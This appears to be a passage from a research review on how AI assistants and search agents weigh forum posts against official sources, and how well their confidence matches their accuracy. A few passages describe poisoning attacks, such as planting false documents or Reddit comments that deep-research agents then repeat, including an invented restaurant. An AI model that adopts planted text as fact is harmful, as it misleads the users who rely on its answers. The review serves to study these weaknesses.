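*Never Come Up Empty* (Lei, Noei and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger system built on 3.4 million Stack Overflow posts about Java and Python, all with accepted answers. A language model first drafted an answer to the question, and the system then searched for accepted answers similar to the draft, because a short question often contains too few clues to match on. Four small open models answered 385 questions based on ones in the archive, with and without retrieval. GPT-4o gave each answer a single score from 1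 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and detail.

| Model | Without retrieval | With Stack Overflow answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 5.31 | 5.95 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 6.14 | 6.31 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.83 | 5.96 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.15 | 5.97 |

Three models improved, and the drop for Qwen3 was within the margin of error. Lei and colleagues suggest that better-trained models need retrieval less. That explanation would fit the simple model, but their figures don't support it well, since Granite started from almost the same score as Qwen3 and still improved.

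The marks also combine accuracy with detail, so a longer answer could score higher without being more correct. The researchers read 20 answers themselves and found that retrieval had helped in 15, often by adding an explanation or a warning about special cases. In the other five, it tended to pull the answer off topic or towards a broader problem than the one in the question.

The same system also answered 5,510 questions posted after the archive's cutoff. When it found a close match, its answers scored well above those that askers had accepted on Stack Overflow (in the second-closest group of matches, 6.20 against 4.91). When the best match was weak, its answers scored below the accepted ones (5.13 against 6.34). These questions had no closed-book comparison, so the scores don't isolate the effect of retrieval. But they suggest caution in using a forum answer to a question that only resembles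 the user's.

### Searching for objections

The system in *SOSecure* (Mukherjee and Hellendoorn, 2025) searches Stack Overflow only after a model has written some code. It looks for answers that contain similar code and have a comment with a security-related word, such as "vulnerable" or "deprecated". It then shows these discussions to the model and asks whether the code needs changing. Mukherjee and Hellendoorn compared this with asking the same model, GPT-4o mini, to review its code for security flaws without the discussions.

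| Source of the flawed Python code | Fixed without help | Fixed with a description of the flaw | Fixed with Stack Overflow discussions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SALLM, a set of security test problems | 49.1% | 60.4% | 71.7% |
| LLMSecEval, another such set | 56.5% | 69.6% | 91.3% |
| LMSys, real conversations with chatbots | 37.5% | 63.3% | 96.7% |

The forum discussions helped more than the name and standard description of the flaw did, and they introduced no new flaws that the checking software could detect. This is the strongest result in favour of forum content, and it comes from a site where nearly half of the Java security answers in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* were insecure. The discussions helped because the system searched for what other users had objected to. An assistant that fetched the highest-scoring answer to the same question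 could easily have copied the flaw.

The LMSys figure warrants some caution because 188 of its 240 cases involved a single type of flaw. In several of these, the code left on a debugging mode that is dangerous on a public website, and the model turned it off after reading a comment that recommended the debugger as "extremely useful". That comment can't have shown that the setting was unsafe, but it may have directed the model to the right line, with the rest coming from what the model had already learned. The software also checked only whether the flaw was gone, not whether the program still worked.

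### Niche and recent questions

Forum content should help most when the model knows little, because p is then low and even a mediocre forum can beat it. *CodeRAG-Bench* provides weak evidence for this, though it tested documentation rather than forum posts. Giving GPT-4o the correct documentation made no real difference across all of ODEX, but raised its score from 20.7% to 27.6% on problems with rarely used libraries. The scores suggest that this group has only 29 problems, so the gain would be two more problems solved.

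For some subjects, forums may be almost the only source. Das, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Layer Retrieval-Augmented Generation Framework*, built a system that used only Reddit posts to answer doctors' questions about ketamine and xylazine, an animal sedative that has spread through the illegal opioid supply in the US. Experts rated the answers to 20 questions, and the median score was full marks both for relevance and for covering what the posts contained.

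Those marks measure faithfulness to the posts, and nobody checked whether the posts were right. Reddit users are well placed to describe what "k cramps", a type of pain that ketamine users report, feel like. But whether naloxone works for a xylazine overdose is a question for toxicologists, and a faithful summary of what users believe could be dangerously wrong. The study also didn't test the models without the posts, so it doesn't show that the posts improved on what the models already knew.

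Retrieving forum content should also help with questions about recent events. If a phone update broke something yesterday, a model trained last year has no data on that update, so a forum where 70% of the answers are right would be a large improvement. This conclusion comes from comparing hypothetical accuracy rates, and there is little direct evidence from forum posts to confirm it.

### Google's AI Overviews

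The experiments above fed text to models under controlled conditions. The best-known test of a product that people use is one that the AI company Oumi ran on Google's AI Overviews at the request of The New York Times. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) explains the method. Oumi entered questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's collection of over 4,000 difficult factual questions with short answers, into Google's search box. GPT-5 judged whether each overview contained the right answer, and Oumi's own model judged whether the passages cited in the overview supported all its claims.

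By February 2026, when Google was using Gemini 3, Oumi could assess both the correctness of the overview's answer and its support in the cited passages for 1,609 questions. The overview had the right answer 91% of the time, but only 39% of overviews were both correct and fully supported. Another 52% were correct but included at least one claim that the cited passages didn't support. Those claims may still be true, since the test checked only whether the answer to the question was correct. The overview may also have drawn on parts of a page outside the cited passage.

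Oumi could assess 158 questions both in late 2025, when Google used Gemini 2, and later, when it used a newer model. Accuracy on these questions rose from 89% to 94%, but the share of answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%, which made the newer model's answers harder for readers to check.

Search seems to help Google's system overall. Google's own tests found that Gemini 3 without search was wrong 28% of the time, according to the New York Times article, republished by the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*. Google said that AI Overviews were more accurate because they draw on search results. The 28% and Oumi's 9% error rate probably come from different questions, so the gap between them is only a rough estimate of the benefit. The gap also reflects search across the whole web, so forum pages could easily reduce accuracy even if search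 improves it overall.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about 3 percentage points of their scores on a smaller, fact-checked version that Google made. That is a fair answer to the complaint about errors, although 3 points is a large difference when the measured error rate is 9%.

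The other objection is stronger, particularly for forum content. SimpleQA consists of trivia questions with one right answer, such as the year a museum opened. It has no questions about whether a product is worth buying or how to fix something, which are more likely to bring up forum content. The article's estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour has the same weakness, because it assumes that every search is as hard as a SimpleQA question and produces an overview.

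### Facebook in right and wrong answers

Facebook was the second most cited site in Oumi's test, and Reddit was the fourth. Google's overviews cited Facebook in 5% of correct answers and 7% of incorrect ones. Taken at face value, these figures mean about 12% of the answers citing Facebook were wrong, compared with about 9% of other answers.

Wrong answers cited Facebook more often than correct ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance. If the percentages apply to the 1,609 questions that Webb describes, 137 answers were wrong, and about ten of those cited Facebook. If wrong answers had cited it at the same rate as correct ones, about seven would have.

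Even a larger gap wouldn't show that Facebook caused the errors. When a question is obscure, Google may find no good page and use Facebook instead, and that lack of good pages also makes a wrong answer more likely. The overview may also cite a page without having taken the answer from it.

In one of the article's own examples, an overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, when the right year was 1986. It cited a Facebook post by his daughter, a travel blog and Wikipedia. The Wikipedia page gave both years. The Facebook post had photos of the museum but didn't give the opening date, so it can't have been the source of the mistake. In a count of citations, this would still be counted as a wrong answer that cited Facebook.

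To find out whether forum pages cause errors, researchers would have to ask the same questions with those pages removed from the results. The article also gives no comparable figures for Reddit, which is closer to a forum than a celebrity's Facebook page is.

### The sources that chat assistants cite

Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues examined the sources cited by four chat assistants in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2026), presented at the EACL computational linguistics conference. They asked the assistants' ordinary web versions about 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues. They worded each claim six ways, three as a fact-checker might ask and three as someone who believed the claim might. They looked up the cited sites in Media Bias/Fact Check, a database of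 site reliability ratings, and used a language model to check whether the cited pages supported the answers.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Perplexity | Qwen Chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rated citations that went to credible sites | 75.2% | 71.4% | 86.3% | 80.0% |
| Rated citations that went to unreliable sites | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Citations that went to social media | 4.7% | 4.3% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
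| Claims that a cited page supported | 82.8% | 84.5% | 86.0% | 74.1% |
| Claims that a credible cited page supported | 77.3% | 75.5% | 81.1% | 71.6% |

The assistants mostly cited credible sources, even for claims that attract misinformation. Fact-checking sites made up 16% to 35% of citations, and social media made up a small share. Perplexity cited social media the least and had the highest share of credible sources, but with only four assistants, that may be a coincidence.

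The study doesn't show whether the answers were true, because Vykopal and colleagues scored only the sources and how well they supported the answers. The researchers also rated all social media as "mixed", so a doctor's careful reply on Reddit would count the same as a conspiracy theory on the same site.

Its most useful finding for forum content may be that an assistant can rarely cite bad sources overall and still rely on them heavily in a few answers. Qwen Chat cited a known disinformation site in only about 4% of conversations, but when one of its answers cited at least one unreliable source, around 60% of the factual claims in that answer rested on such sources. An assistant that rarely cites Reddit could likewise rely on it heavily in the few answers that do cite it.

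## How does a model weigh a forum post against other sources?

Suppose an assistant retrieves a Reddit comment that blames E15 on the drain pump and a Bosch support page that blames it on a leak. This is a source conflict, where two retrieved texts give different answers to the same question. The owner gets the right answer only if the assistant gives more weight to the support page. Its choice could depend on who published each text, how closely each fits the question, and how many other texts agree with it.

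### Invented sources, invented facts

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether the name of a source alone affects which of two conflicting facts a model picks. They gave 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about people, buildings and products, all invented so that the models couldn't know the answers from training. In one prompt, two tables about a woman called Sarah Kim differ only in her date of birth and the source named in the heading. One source is the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights" and the other is a social media user, such as @AthleticStub3286. The model has to pick one of the dates.

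The researchers measured how much naming the sources changed the model's answer:

preference for source A = probability of A's answer with sources named − probability of A's answer with no sources named

If a model gives the registry's date a 50% probability when the sources are unnamed and 60% when they are named, its preference for the registry is 10 percentage points. Subtracting the first figure from the second removes any bias the model has towards one of the dates itself. The researchers also ran every prompt with the tables in reverse order, because many models favour whichever table comes first or last.

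All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one marked "No source available". Overall, government bodies ranked first, then newspapers, then named individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government bodies and newspapers above both named individuals and social media users. The models also favoured newspapers with a higher circulation over those with a lower one, and social media accounts with at least 1,000 followers over those with fewer than 100.

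This ranking doesn't show how strong the preferences are, and they can be slight. Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, preferred government bodies to social media users by only 3.4 points.

The effect of follower counts is also less consistent than these results suggest. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models and found that some preferred sources with fewer followers. GPT-4.1 Mini seemed to favour smaller accounts when asked to compare them directly, but larger ones when it chose between articles. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons that used its full name, but in only 53% of those that used its X handle, @apfactcheck. An expert who posts under a username may likewise get little credit for their expertise.

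A fixed ranking of sources would work poorly for some questions, since other parents can describe a child's recovery from surgery better than a government page can. Khan and colleagues found that models adjust to the topic when choosing between academic journals. The models picked the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health papers but 19% of the time for computer vision papers. Neither study tested whether models similarly favour Stack Overflow for a programming question.

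Schuster and colleagues then added a third option, "Can't be answered". This was the sensible choice because nothing in the prompt could settle the conflict. Seven of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 4%, whether or not the prompt named the sources. Only two models, both from the Qwen2.5 family, ever gave it more than 50%. Most of these models would probably pick either the pump or the leak without telling the owner that the sources disagree.

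### Repetition can reverse the ranking

Schuster and colleagues also put one government table against social media users who agreed with each other. They presented the agreement in three ways and measured how much each changed the models' preference compared with a single social media table.

| Social media side of the conflict | Average shift | Side the models preferred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points | social media |
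| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points | social media |
| One table that names two users | 6.2 points | government |

The models treated two users who agreed almost the same as one user who posted twice, although two people who agree are usually better evidence. When a single table named both users, the models still preferred the government source. Most of the shift therefore came from seeing the same text again, and little came from the number of people behind it. People have a similar weakness, the illusory truth effect, in which a claim seems more accurate when they hear it a second time.

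Threads contain a lot of repetition. If a dozen comments blame the pump and Bosch's page mentions the leak once, the thread could outweigh the page even if the model gives Bosch more weight than any single commenter. Comments that merely copy the first diagnosis would add to the effect. A reply that quotes the pump theory to reject it might too, because it repeats the claim. The tables in the experiment were identical, but commenters mostly use their own words, and paraphrases could have a weaker effect.

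Telling the models to assess each source's credibility and disregard "simple repetition" weakened the effect, but only the largest Llama model consistently returned to its original ranking. Training worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B to answer prompts with a repeated table as the original model had answered them without the repeat, and combined this with an instruction to consider credibility.

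In conflicts between a government body and an unnamed source, training reduced the shift caused by repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.55 points, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government. In conflicts between government and social media, the shift fell by 78.3%. The training examples had included only newspapers and named individuals, so the effect of training carried over to other kinds of source.

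This result is promising, but it comes from one small model on an artificial task. Schuster and colleagues point out that deleting the duplicate table would have worked too, but a real thread has no exact duplicates to delete. A model trained to ignore repetition might also ignore useful agreement between owners who tested a fix separately.

### Copies and independent reports

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tests whether models can tell copies from independent reports. The researchers gave 13 models invented scenarios with conflicting reports and changed one detail at a time. Repeating a report changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 2.0 percentage points, and having another speaker pass on the same report changed them by 5.7 points. Giving that second speaker separate evidence changed them by 58.7 points. The same change shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 75.0 points and GPT-6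 Sol's by 42.3.

These models seem to handle repetition much better than the older ones in *Whose Facts Win?*. Models may have improved, but the task was also easier because each scenario stated where the reports came from, which forum threads rarely do.

The scenarios also tested whether models use a source's track record. One source had been right in 7 of 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. The researchers swapped the two records and measured how much the models' choices changed.

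| Model | Identified the source with the better record | Change in choices after the swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |

Nearly all of these models could identify the more reliable source when asked, but some didn't use that judgment when answering. Asking an assistant whether it trusts Bosch more than a Reddit user is therefore a poor way to predict which one it will follow. The gap can narrow, though. In two Qwen models whose answers had barely depended on track records, restating the facts in an orderly list and adding a rule for weighing them raised the effect of a swap to about 65 points.

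### Relevance and the look of rigour

Models also respond to the text itself. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave GPT-4, LLaMA-2 and three other models contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. Each question came with one real web paragraph for "yes" and one for "no". The researchers recorded which paragraph the model's answer agreed with, then edited the paragraphs to see which changes made the model agree with them more often.

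Adding an opening line stating that the text was about the question made a paragraph win substantially more often. Adding scientific references or making the text sound more confident had no effect or made it win slightly less often. If current models still behave this way, forums have an advantage, because a thread's title often matches the next person's question almost word for word. A manual may list E15 in a table of codes, with no sentence that resembles the question.

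All five models are long out of date, and newer ones seem to respond to some signs of rigour. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) uses a setting closer to a forum. Each model read a simulated workplace message thread in which four sources estimated a figure, such as a company's customer retention, and then the model gave its own estimate. One source disagreed with the rest, and the researchers scored its influence from 0, if the model kept to the others' estimate, to 1, if it adopted the dissenter's.

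A dissenter in the thread who made a claim without support had almost no influence. When the dissenter added a plausible description of a method and sound statistics, the influence on Claude Opus 4.5 was 0.68, and it was still 0.67 when the statistics were impossible. On the customer retention question, Opus 4.5 identified the impossible figure every time it reviewed the claim alone, but flagged it in only 15.4% of cases when the claim was part of the thread. Telling models to check the numbers also made most of them rely less on sound statistics.

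A forum comment with invented test results could therefore carry more weight than an honest comment like "mine turned out to be a leak". Reddit Answers also selects formal comments more often than personal ones, so the honest comment may be less likely to be selected and may count for less if it is.

### Real sites and longer searches

The clearest evidence that models pay little attention to where a claim comes from is an experiment with 132 real news sites. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, questions with numerical answers. They then told the model that one of the sites gave a certain figure and asked again. The correlation between how much the model changed its answer and the site's reliability was only 0.03, and the correlation with the site's popularity was 0.07. Newer and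 larger models did no better at favouring reliable sites.

Newer models were better at judging the claim itself. When GPT-5's first answer was right, it kept that answer 92% of the time after seeing a false figure, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5. An assistant can become better at rejecting bad corrections without paying more attention to who made them. That helps when the model already knows the subject, but less with a new error code, because the model has little to check the comment against.

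These results don't contradict the ranking in *Whose Facts Win?*. A model may distinguish a civil registry from an anonymous user but not a careful news site from a careless one. The sites' claims in the news experiment also conflicted with answers the models already had, whereas no model could have known Sarah Kim's date of birth.

Source names matter in realistic searches. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on live web searches for products, hotels and academic papers. It compared pairs of results where one met one more of the user's requirements than the other, counting only cases where the model picked exactly one of the two. When the worse result came from a site the model favoured and the better one from a site it avoided, the model picked the worse one 68% of the time (the median across models and search topics). With the sites reversed,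 that fell to 2%. Hiding the site names weakened the preference, as did supplying information missing from a result. Models may therefore rely more on a site's name when they have only a search snippet, but the study didn't include forums.

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave deep-research agents false documents in four styles, including posts, and counted how many of the agents' reports adopted the false conclusion.

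| Style of the false document | Open-source agents | Gemini Deep Research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Academic paper | 61.0% | 54% |
| Blog | 53.0% | 41% |
| News article | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media post | 37.5% | 28% |

Agents adopted false conclusions from posts less often than from papers, but still did so in more than a quarter of reports. They might adopt them less often from an anonymous comment, because the posts in this comparison carried the name of a prestigious institution. When papers came from an obscure institution instead, Gemini's adoption rate fell from 54% to 8%, while the open-source agents' rate fell only from 61.0% to 46.2%.

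The number of documents also mattered for Gemini, whose rate doubled from 27% with one false paper to 54% with three and then levelled off. For the open-source agents, the rate was already 54.7% with one paper, and adding more made little difference. Repetition may matter less once one document has misled the agent.

### "Treated almost the same"

In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, Tingwei Zhang, a Cornell researcher who studied deep-research agents, says that a random Reddit comment and an article from a government website are "treated almost the same". His co-author Hal Triedman adds that many of these systems judge a text's accuracy by its similarity to the query, which fits what Wan and colleagues found in 2024.

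Zhang's remark is an interpretation of the Cornell results, which don't measure it directly. Zhang and colleagues tracked how often text added to user-generated pages reached the agents' reports. This shows that agents use such text, but not whether they would have used it more readily from a government page.

His view can be right about ordinary searches even if models rank government sources above social media in a test. Schuster and colleagues used tables that were identical except for the source named in the heading, and forced a choice between them. A preference of a few points can decide such a tie. In a long search, one page may fit the question better, be longer or repeat its claim more often, and any of these could outweigh a small preference for another page's source. Wan and colleagues removed web addresses, publication dates and page headings, so their models had no direct way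 to favour an official page.

Agents also often find no conflict between sources. In one Cornell example, an agent writing a report on Mexican restaurants near Austin added an invented restaurant from a Reddit page to a list of real ones. No official source had denied that the restaurant existed, so the agent could include it without rejecting another source's claim. A question about E15 is different because the pump and the leak are competing explanations.

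A site's name is also a crude label for forum content. It can distinguish Reddit from Bosch, but it is the same for every comment in a thread, whether a repair technician or a joker wrote it. To weigh comments against each other, a model would need usernames, badges, scores and the order of replies, and these experiments didn't test whether models use such details well.

Nobody seems to have tested how commercial models weigh real forum threads against official pages, which is the biggest gap in the research. Schuster and colleagues tested only open-weight models and didn't have them write out answers or reason step by step. Zhu and colleagues tested Gemini, but with generated documents that they uploaded as files. RAGuard used real Reddit posts, but apparently without the replies.

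Researchers could test this directly by giving current assistants the same thread and support page and changing one thing at a time. They could swap the site names, delete comments that repeat the pump theory, or add a badge to the technician who suspects a leak. If swapping the names left the answers unchanged, Zhang's claim would hold for threads too. If deleting the repeats changed the answers, the repetition effect would extend to claims that people repeat in their own words.

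## Does the answer show the right amount of confidence?

A wrong answer does less harm when the assistant expresses the right amount of doubt. If an assistant wrongly says that a dishwasher's E15 error is "probably" a dead pump, the owner may look for a leak before buying a new pump. The owner is more likely to order the pump if the assistant states the diagnosis as a fact.

The usual measure of this is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into groups by stated confidence, often ten groups, and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

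ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

Here, n_g is the number of answers in group g, and N is the total number of answers. Suppose an assistant answers 100 repair questions. It is 90% sure of 60 answers, and 45 of those (75%) are right. It is 60% sure of the other 40, and 26 of those (65%) are right. The gaps are 15 and 5 percentage points, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

ECE doesn't show the direction of the error. This assistant is too sure in the first group and slightly too unsure in the second. ECE can also be 0 when the assistant's confidence doesn't help the owner decide which answers to check. This would happen if the assistant were "71% sure" of every answer, because 71 of the 100 are right. Many studies therefore also report how often a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, which would be 50% by chance.

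### Small models with noisy passages

In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well models' confidence matched their accuracy when they were given retrieved text. They gave four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (small by current standards) 2,550 questions from four standard datasets, with three Wikipedia passages per question. The models gave each answer with a confidence from 0% to 100%. Their average expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.41 and 0.58, depending on the model and the search method. A model that was 90% sure of answers that were right half the time would have an ECE of 0.4.

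To find out why, the researchers controlled what two of the models read. Each question came with a passage containing the right answer, either alone or with two unhelpful passages written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table gives ECE averaged over the four question sets and the possible positions of the correct passage.

| Passages given to the model | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
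| Correct passage only | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Correct passage and two on unrelated subjects | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Correct passage and two on the topic, without the answer | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Correct passage and two that support wrong answers | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Passages that supported wrong answers harmed calibration by far the most. On the two question sets with confidence charts, confidence stayed about the same while expected calibration error (ECE) rose by roughly 0.3, so accuracy must have fallen by roughly 30 points. Confidence also stopped separating right answers from wrong ones. A right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one about two times in three with only the correct passage, but only about half the time, no better than chance, with the conflicting passages.

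Irrelevant passages had a smaller effect, but they made both models more confident without giving them any reason to be. In one of the paper's examples, a question about the Paris climate agreement comes with a passage about baking sourdough bread. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models become falsely certain because they have more text.

Whether an answer shows the right amount of confidence may depend on how researchers measure confidence. In *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024) gave nine older models multiple-choice medical questions and measured confidence as the probability a model assigned to its chosen option. Unrelated documents rarely raised that probability, but Phi-3.5 was a clear exception. On questions it got wrong, its average confidence was 51% without documents and at least 80% with three unrelated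 ones.

Retrieval still improved calibration overall in the study by Liu and colleagues. With a plain prompt, the four models' average ECE fell from 0.59 without passages to 0.46 with Wikipedia passages from a keyword search. The researchers suggest that the passages may help a model's confidence reflect the limits of its knowledge. A simpler explanation is that the models were already overconfident, and Wikipedia raised their accuracy closer to their confidence. Forum text might not bring the same benefit. In the RAGuard test, Reddit posts lowered accuracy on political claims, which would make calibration worse unless the models also became less confident.

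### From Wikipedia passages to forum threads

None of the text in the NOVA study came from a forum. The questions were factual and had short answers, and the misleading passages were fluent paragraphs written to support a particular mistake.

The direction of the main result probably holds for forum threads, because a thread often contains both right and wrong answers. If five people blame the pump and one blames a leak, an assistant may pick the pump and sound as sure as if everyone had agreed. The effect could be stronger than in the experiment, because threads often repeat one wrong answer and repetition sways many models. In the paper's main example, the wrong passages disagreed with each other.

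Other features of a thread could weaken the effect. A reply such as "no, I tried that" marks the disagreement openly, which the paragraphs in the experiment never did. Commenters also write "I think" or "not sure, but", and a model could use those words to lower its own confidence if they are still in the text when it writes the answer. Digressions may do little harm, because most are on the same general subject as the question, and passages of that kind raised ECE by only 0.02 to 0.05 in the experiment.

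Searches of recent papers found no calibration test that gave models retrieved forum text, though one may exist. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026), a study of biomedical questions, notes that most retrieval research evaluates answer quality, not whether confidence is reliable when the evidence is noisy or contradictory.

*Label Over Logic?* (2026) comes closest to addressing whether a forum's name should lower a model's confidence. Three models judged whether arguments contained a fallacy, under different labels for the argument's source, and their confidence hardly changed with the label. That is sensible for this task, because whether an argument contains a fallacy doesn't depend on who wrote it. It would be a problem if the same models were as confident in a drug dose from an anonymous commenter as in one from a hospital, but the study didn't test that.

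### Teaching a model to be less sure

Liu and colleagues propose three rules for a model that reads retrieved text:

- If passages contradict each other, answer from training alone, with the confidence that answer deserves.
- Ignore irrelevant passages, so that adding them changes neither the answer nor the confidence.
- If no passage helps, answer from training alone.

To teach the models these rules, the researchers had each model answer questions with mixed passages many times. They kept the responses in which the model judged the passages correctly and followed the rules. From these, they chose the one whose confidence was nearest to 100% for a right answer or 0% for a wrong one. This left about 2,000 examples per model, which they used for further training.

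Training lowered average expected calibration error (ECE) on the test questions from 0.41 to 0.30. Putting the rules in the prompt without training achieved about half that reduction. Training also worked with real Wikipedia passages from a keyword search, lowering ECE from 0.46 to 0.32. Accuracy rose by one or two points for three models but fell by about five for Llama. An error of 0.3 is still large, so the trained models were less overconfident but not well calibrated.

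One of the paper's examples shows a possible drawback of the first rule. The question asks which planet an alien in *The Simpsons* comes from, and one passage gives the right answer, Rigel VII, while two give different wrong ones. Before training, Llama gave one of the wrong planets with 80% confidence. After training, it detected the contradiction, disregarded all three passages and answered "Xenon Prime" with 10% confidence. Its confidence was much more appropriate, but its answer was still wrong even though one passage contained the right one.

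Applying that rule strictly to forums would exclude most threads, because someone nearly always disagrees. This does little harm if the model's training covered the subject well. But for an obscure error code, the thread may contain the only evidence, and a model that falls back on its training would be guessing. The model would do better to weigh the replies and lower its confidence according to how much they disagree.

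Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, take a different approach, published in October. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from a reward for each one. If c is the model's confidence, the rewards are:

right answer: 1 − 0.5(1 − c)²

wrong answer: −1 − 0.5c²

A wrong answer at 90% confidence gets a reward of −1.41, while the same answer at 30% gets −1.05. The model can also reply "I don't know" for a reward between −0.5 and 0.5, which is higher if most of its other attempts at the same question were wrong.

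The training cut ECE by 30.8% on average across two older models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and three question sets. These models also read Wikipedia passages, and the figure covers only the questions they chose to answer. On one set of real search questions, LLaMA3's ECE fell from 0.32 to 0.19. The paper's other scores imply that LLaMA3 answered 39% of those questions after training, down from 64%, but got about 27% of all the questions right both before and after, so the answers it stopped giving would mostly have been wrong.

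Training like this might help stop models from picking a side when their sources conflict and nothing can settle the matter. It wouldn't necessarily make the wording of an answer more honest, because CalibraRL measures confidence as the average probability that the model assigns to the words it writes, which a reader never sees.

### Newer models on very hard searches

Larger models from 2026 are also badly overconfident on hard questions, even with live web search. *LoHoSearch* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 544 questions built from chains of obscure Wikipedia entries. *K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) used 300 hard questions about Korea and allowed ten searches per question. The table gives accuracy and calibration error in percent.

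| Model | LoHoSearch accuracy | LoHoSearch calibration error | K-BrowseComp accuracy | K-BrowseComp calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.7 | 48 | 45.7 | 31.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 16.0 | 35 | 30.0 | 17.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 12.8 | 58 | 30.7 | 27.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.3 | 35 | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.3 | 72 | not tested | not tested |

Gemini's figures would fit a model whose confidence is typically 80 to 85% on answers that are right 13% of the time. More accurate models weren't always better calibrated. GPT-5.5 got the most questions right in both tests, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a much lower calibration error.

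DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a smaller model, gave confidence scores that were far too high overall, but they were still higher when its answers were right. When Zhao and colleagues ran it 16 times on each question and kept the answer with the highest confidence, accuracy was 24.6%, compared with 9.3% for a single attempt.

These errors are probably much larger than they would be in everyday use. The researchers chose questions that models would fail, and a model that is nearly always wrong can be overconfident by a wide margin. Some models in LoHoSearch also left out the confidence score, which makes the figures less reliable. Neither study separated forum pages from other sources or compared the results with closed-book answers, so they can't show whether search improved calibration. The models tested are also a generation behind the strongest ones of late 2026.

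### How citations affect the reader

Most assistants don't show a confidence percentage next to each answer, so readers have to judge its reliability from other signs, such as the wording and the links. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied which of these answers people prefer. For seven weeks in spring 2025, visitors to a public website asked their own questions, saw answers from two anonymous assistants with web search, and could vote for the better one. The study collected 24,069 conversations and about 12,000 votes.

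The researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates the strength of competitors from the results of their contests. They added features of the answers to it:

log odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + β × (difference in the feature)

The coefficient β measures how strongly a feature is associated with winning. With a β of 0.285, each unit of difference in the feature multiplies the odds of winning by e^0.285, or about 1.33. That raises the chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to 57%. A unit here is a step on a normalised scale, not one extra citation.

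| Feature of the answer | β | Chance of winning an otherwise even contest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greater length | 0.334 | 58% |
| More citations that support the claim | 0.285 | 57% |
| More citations that are irrelevant to the claim | 0.273 | 57% |
| More citations of any kind | 0.209 | 55% |
| Cites technical sites, such as Stack Overflow | 0.073 | 52% |
| Cites community platforms, such as Substack | 0.061 | 52% |
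| Cites social media, such as TikTok | 0.057 | 51% |
| Cites Wikipedia | −0.071 | 48% |

Irrelevant citations correlated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones did. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect in either direction. People probably don't open most of the links, so they don't see whether the pages support the claims.

The preference for community sites over Wikipedia is much weaker. Miroyan and colleagues read some of the losing answers that cited Wikipedia and suggest that its articles are often too broad for the question or too old for current events. Preferring a recent, specific page is reasonable. The categories also don't match forum content closely, since they count Substack, which is mainly a newsletter platform, as a community site.

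The researchers stress that all of these coefficients are correlations. An answer with more links may also be more complete or come from a longer search, and people may have voted for those qualities. The comparison of supporting and irrelevant citations uses only about 800 conversations, and a language model classified the citations. Some of those it labeled irrelevant linked to pages about the right subject, but the claim went slightly beyond what the page said. A vote also shows that someone preferred an answer, not necessarily that they believed it. To test trust directly, researchers could show people identical answers with supporting links, irrelevant links or none, and ask how sure they are that each answer is true.

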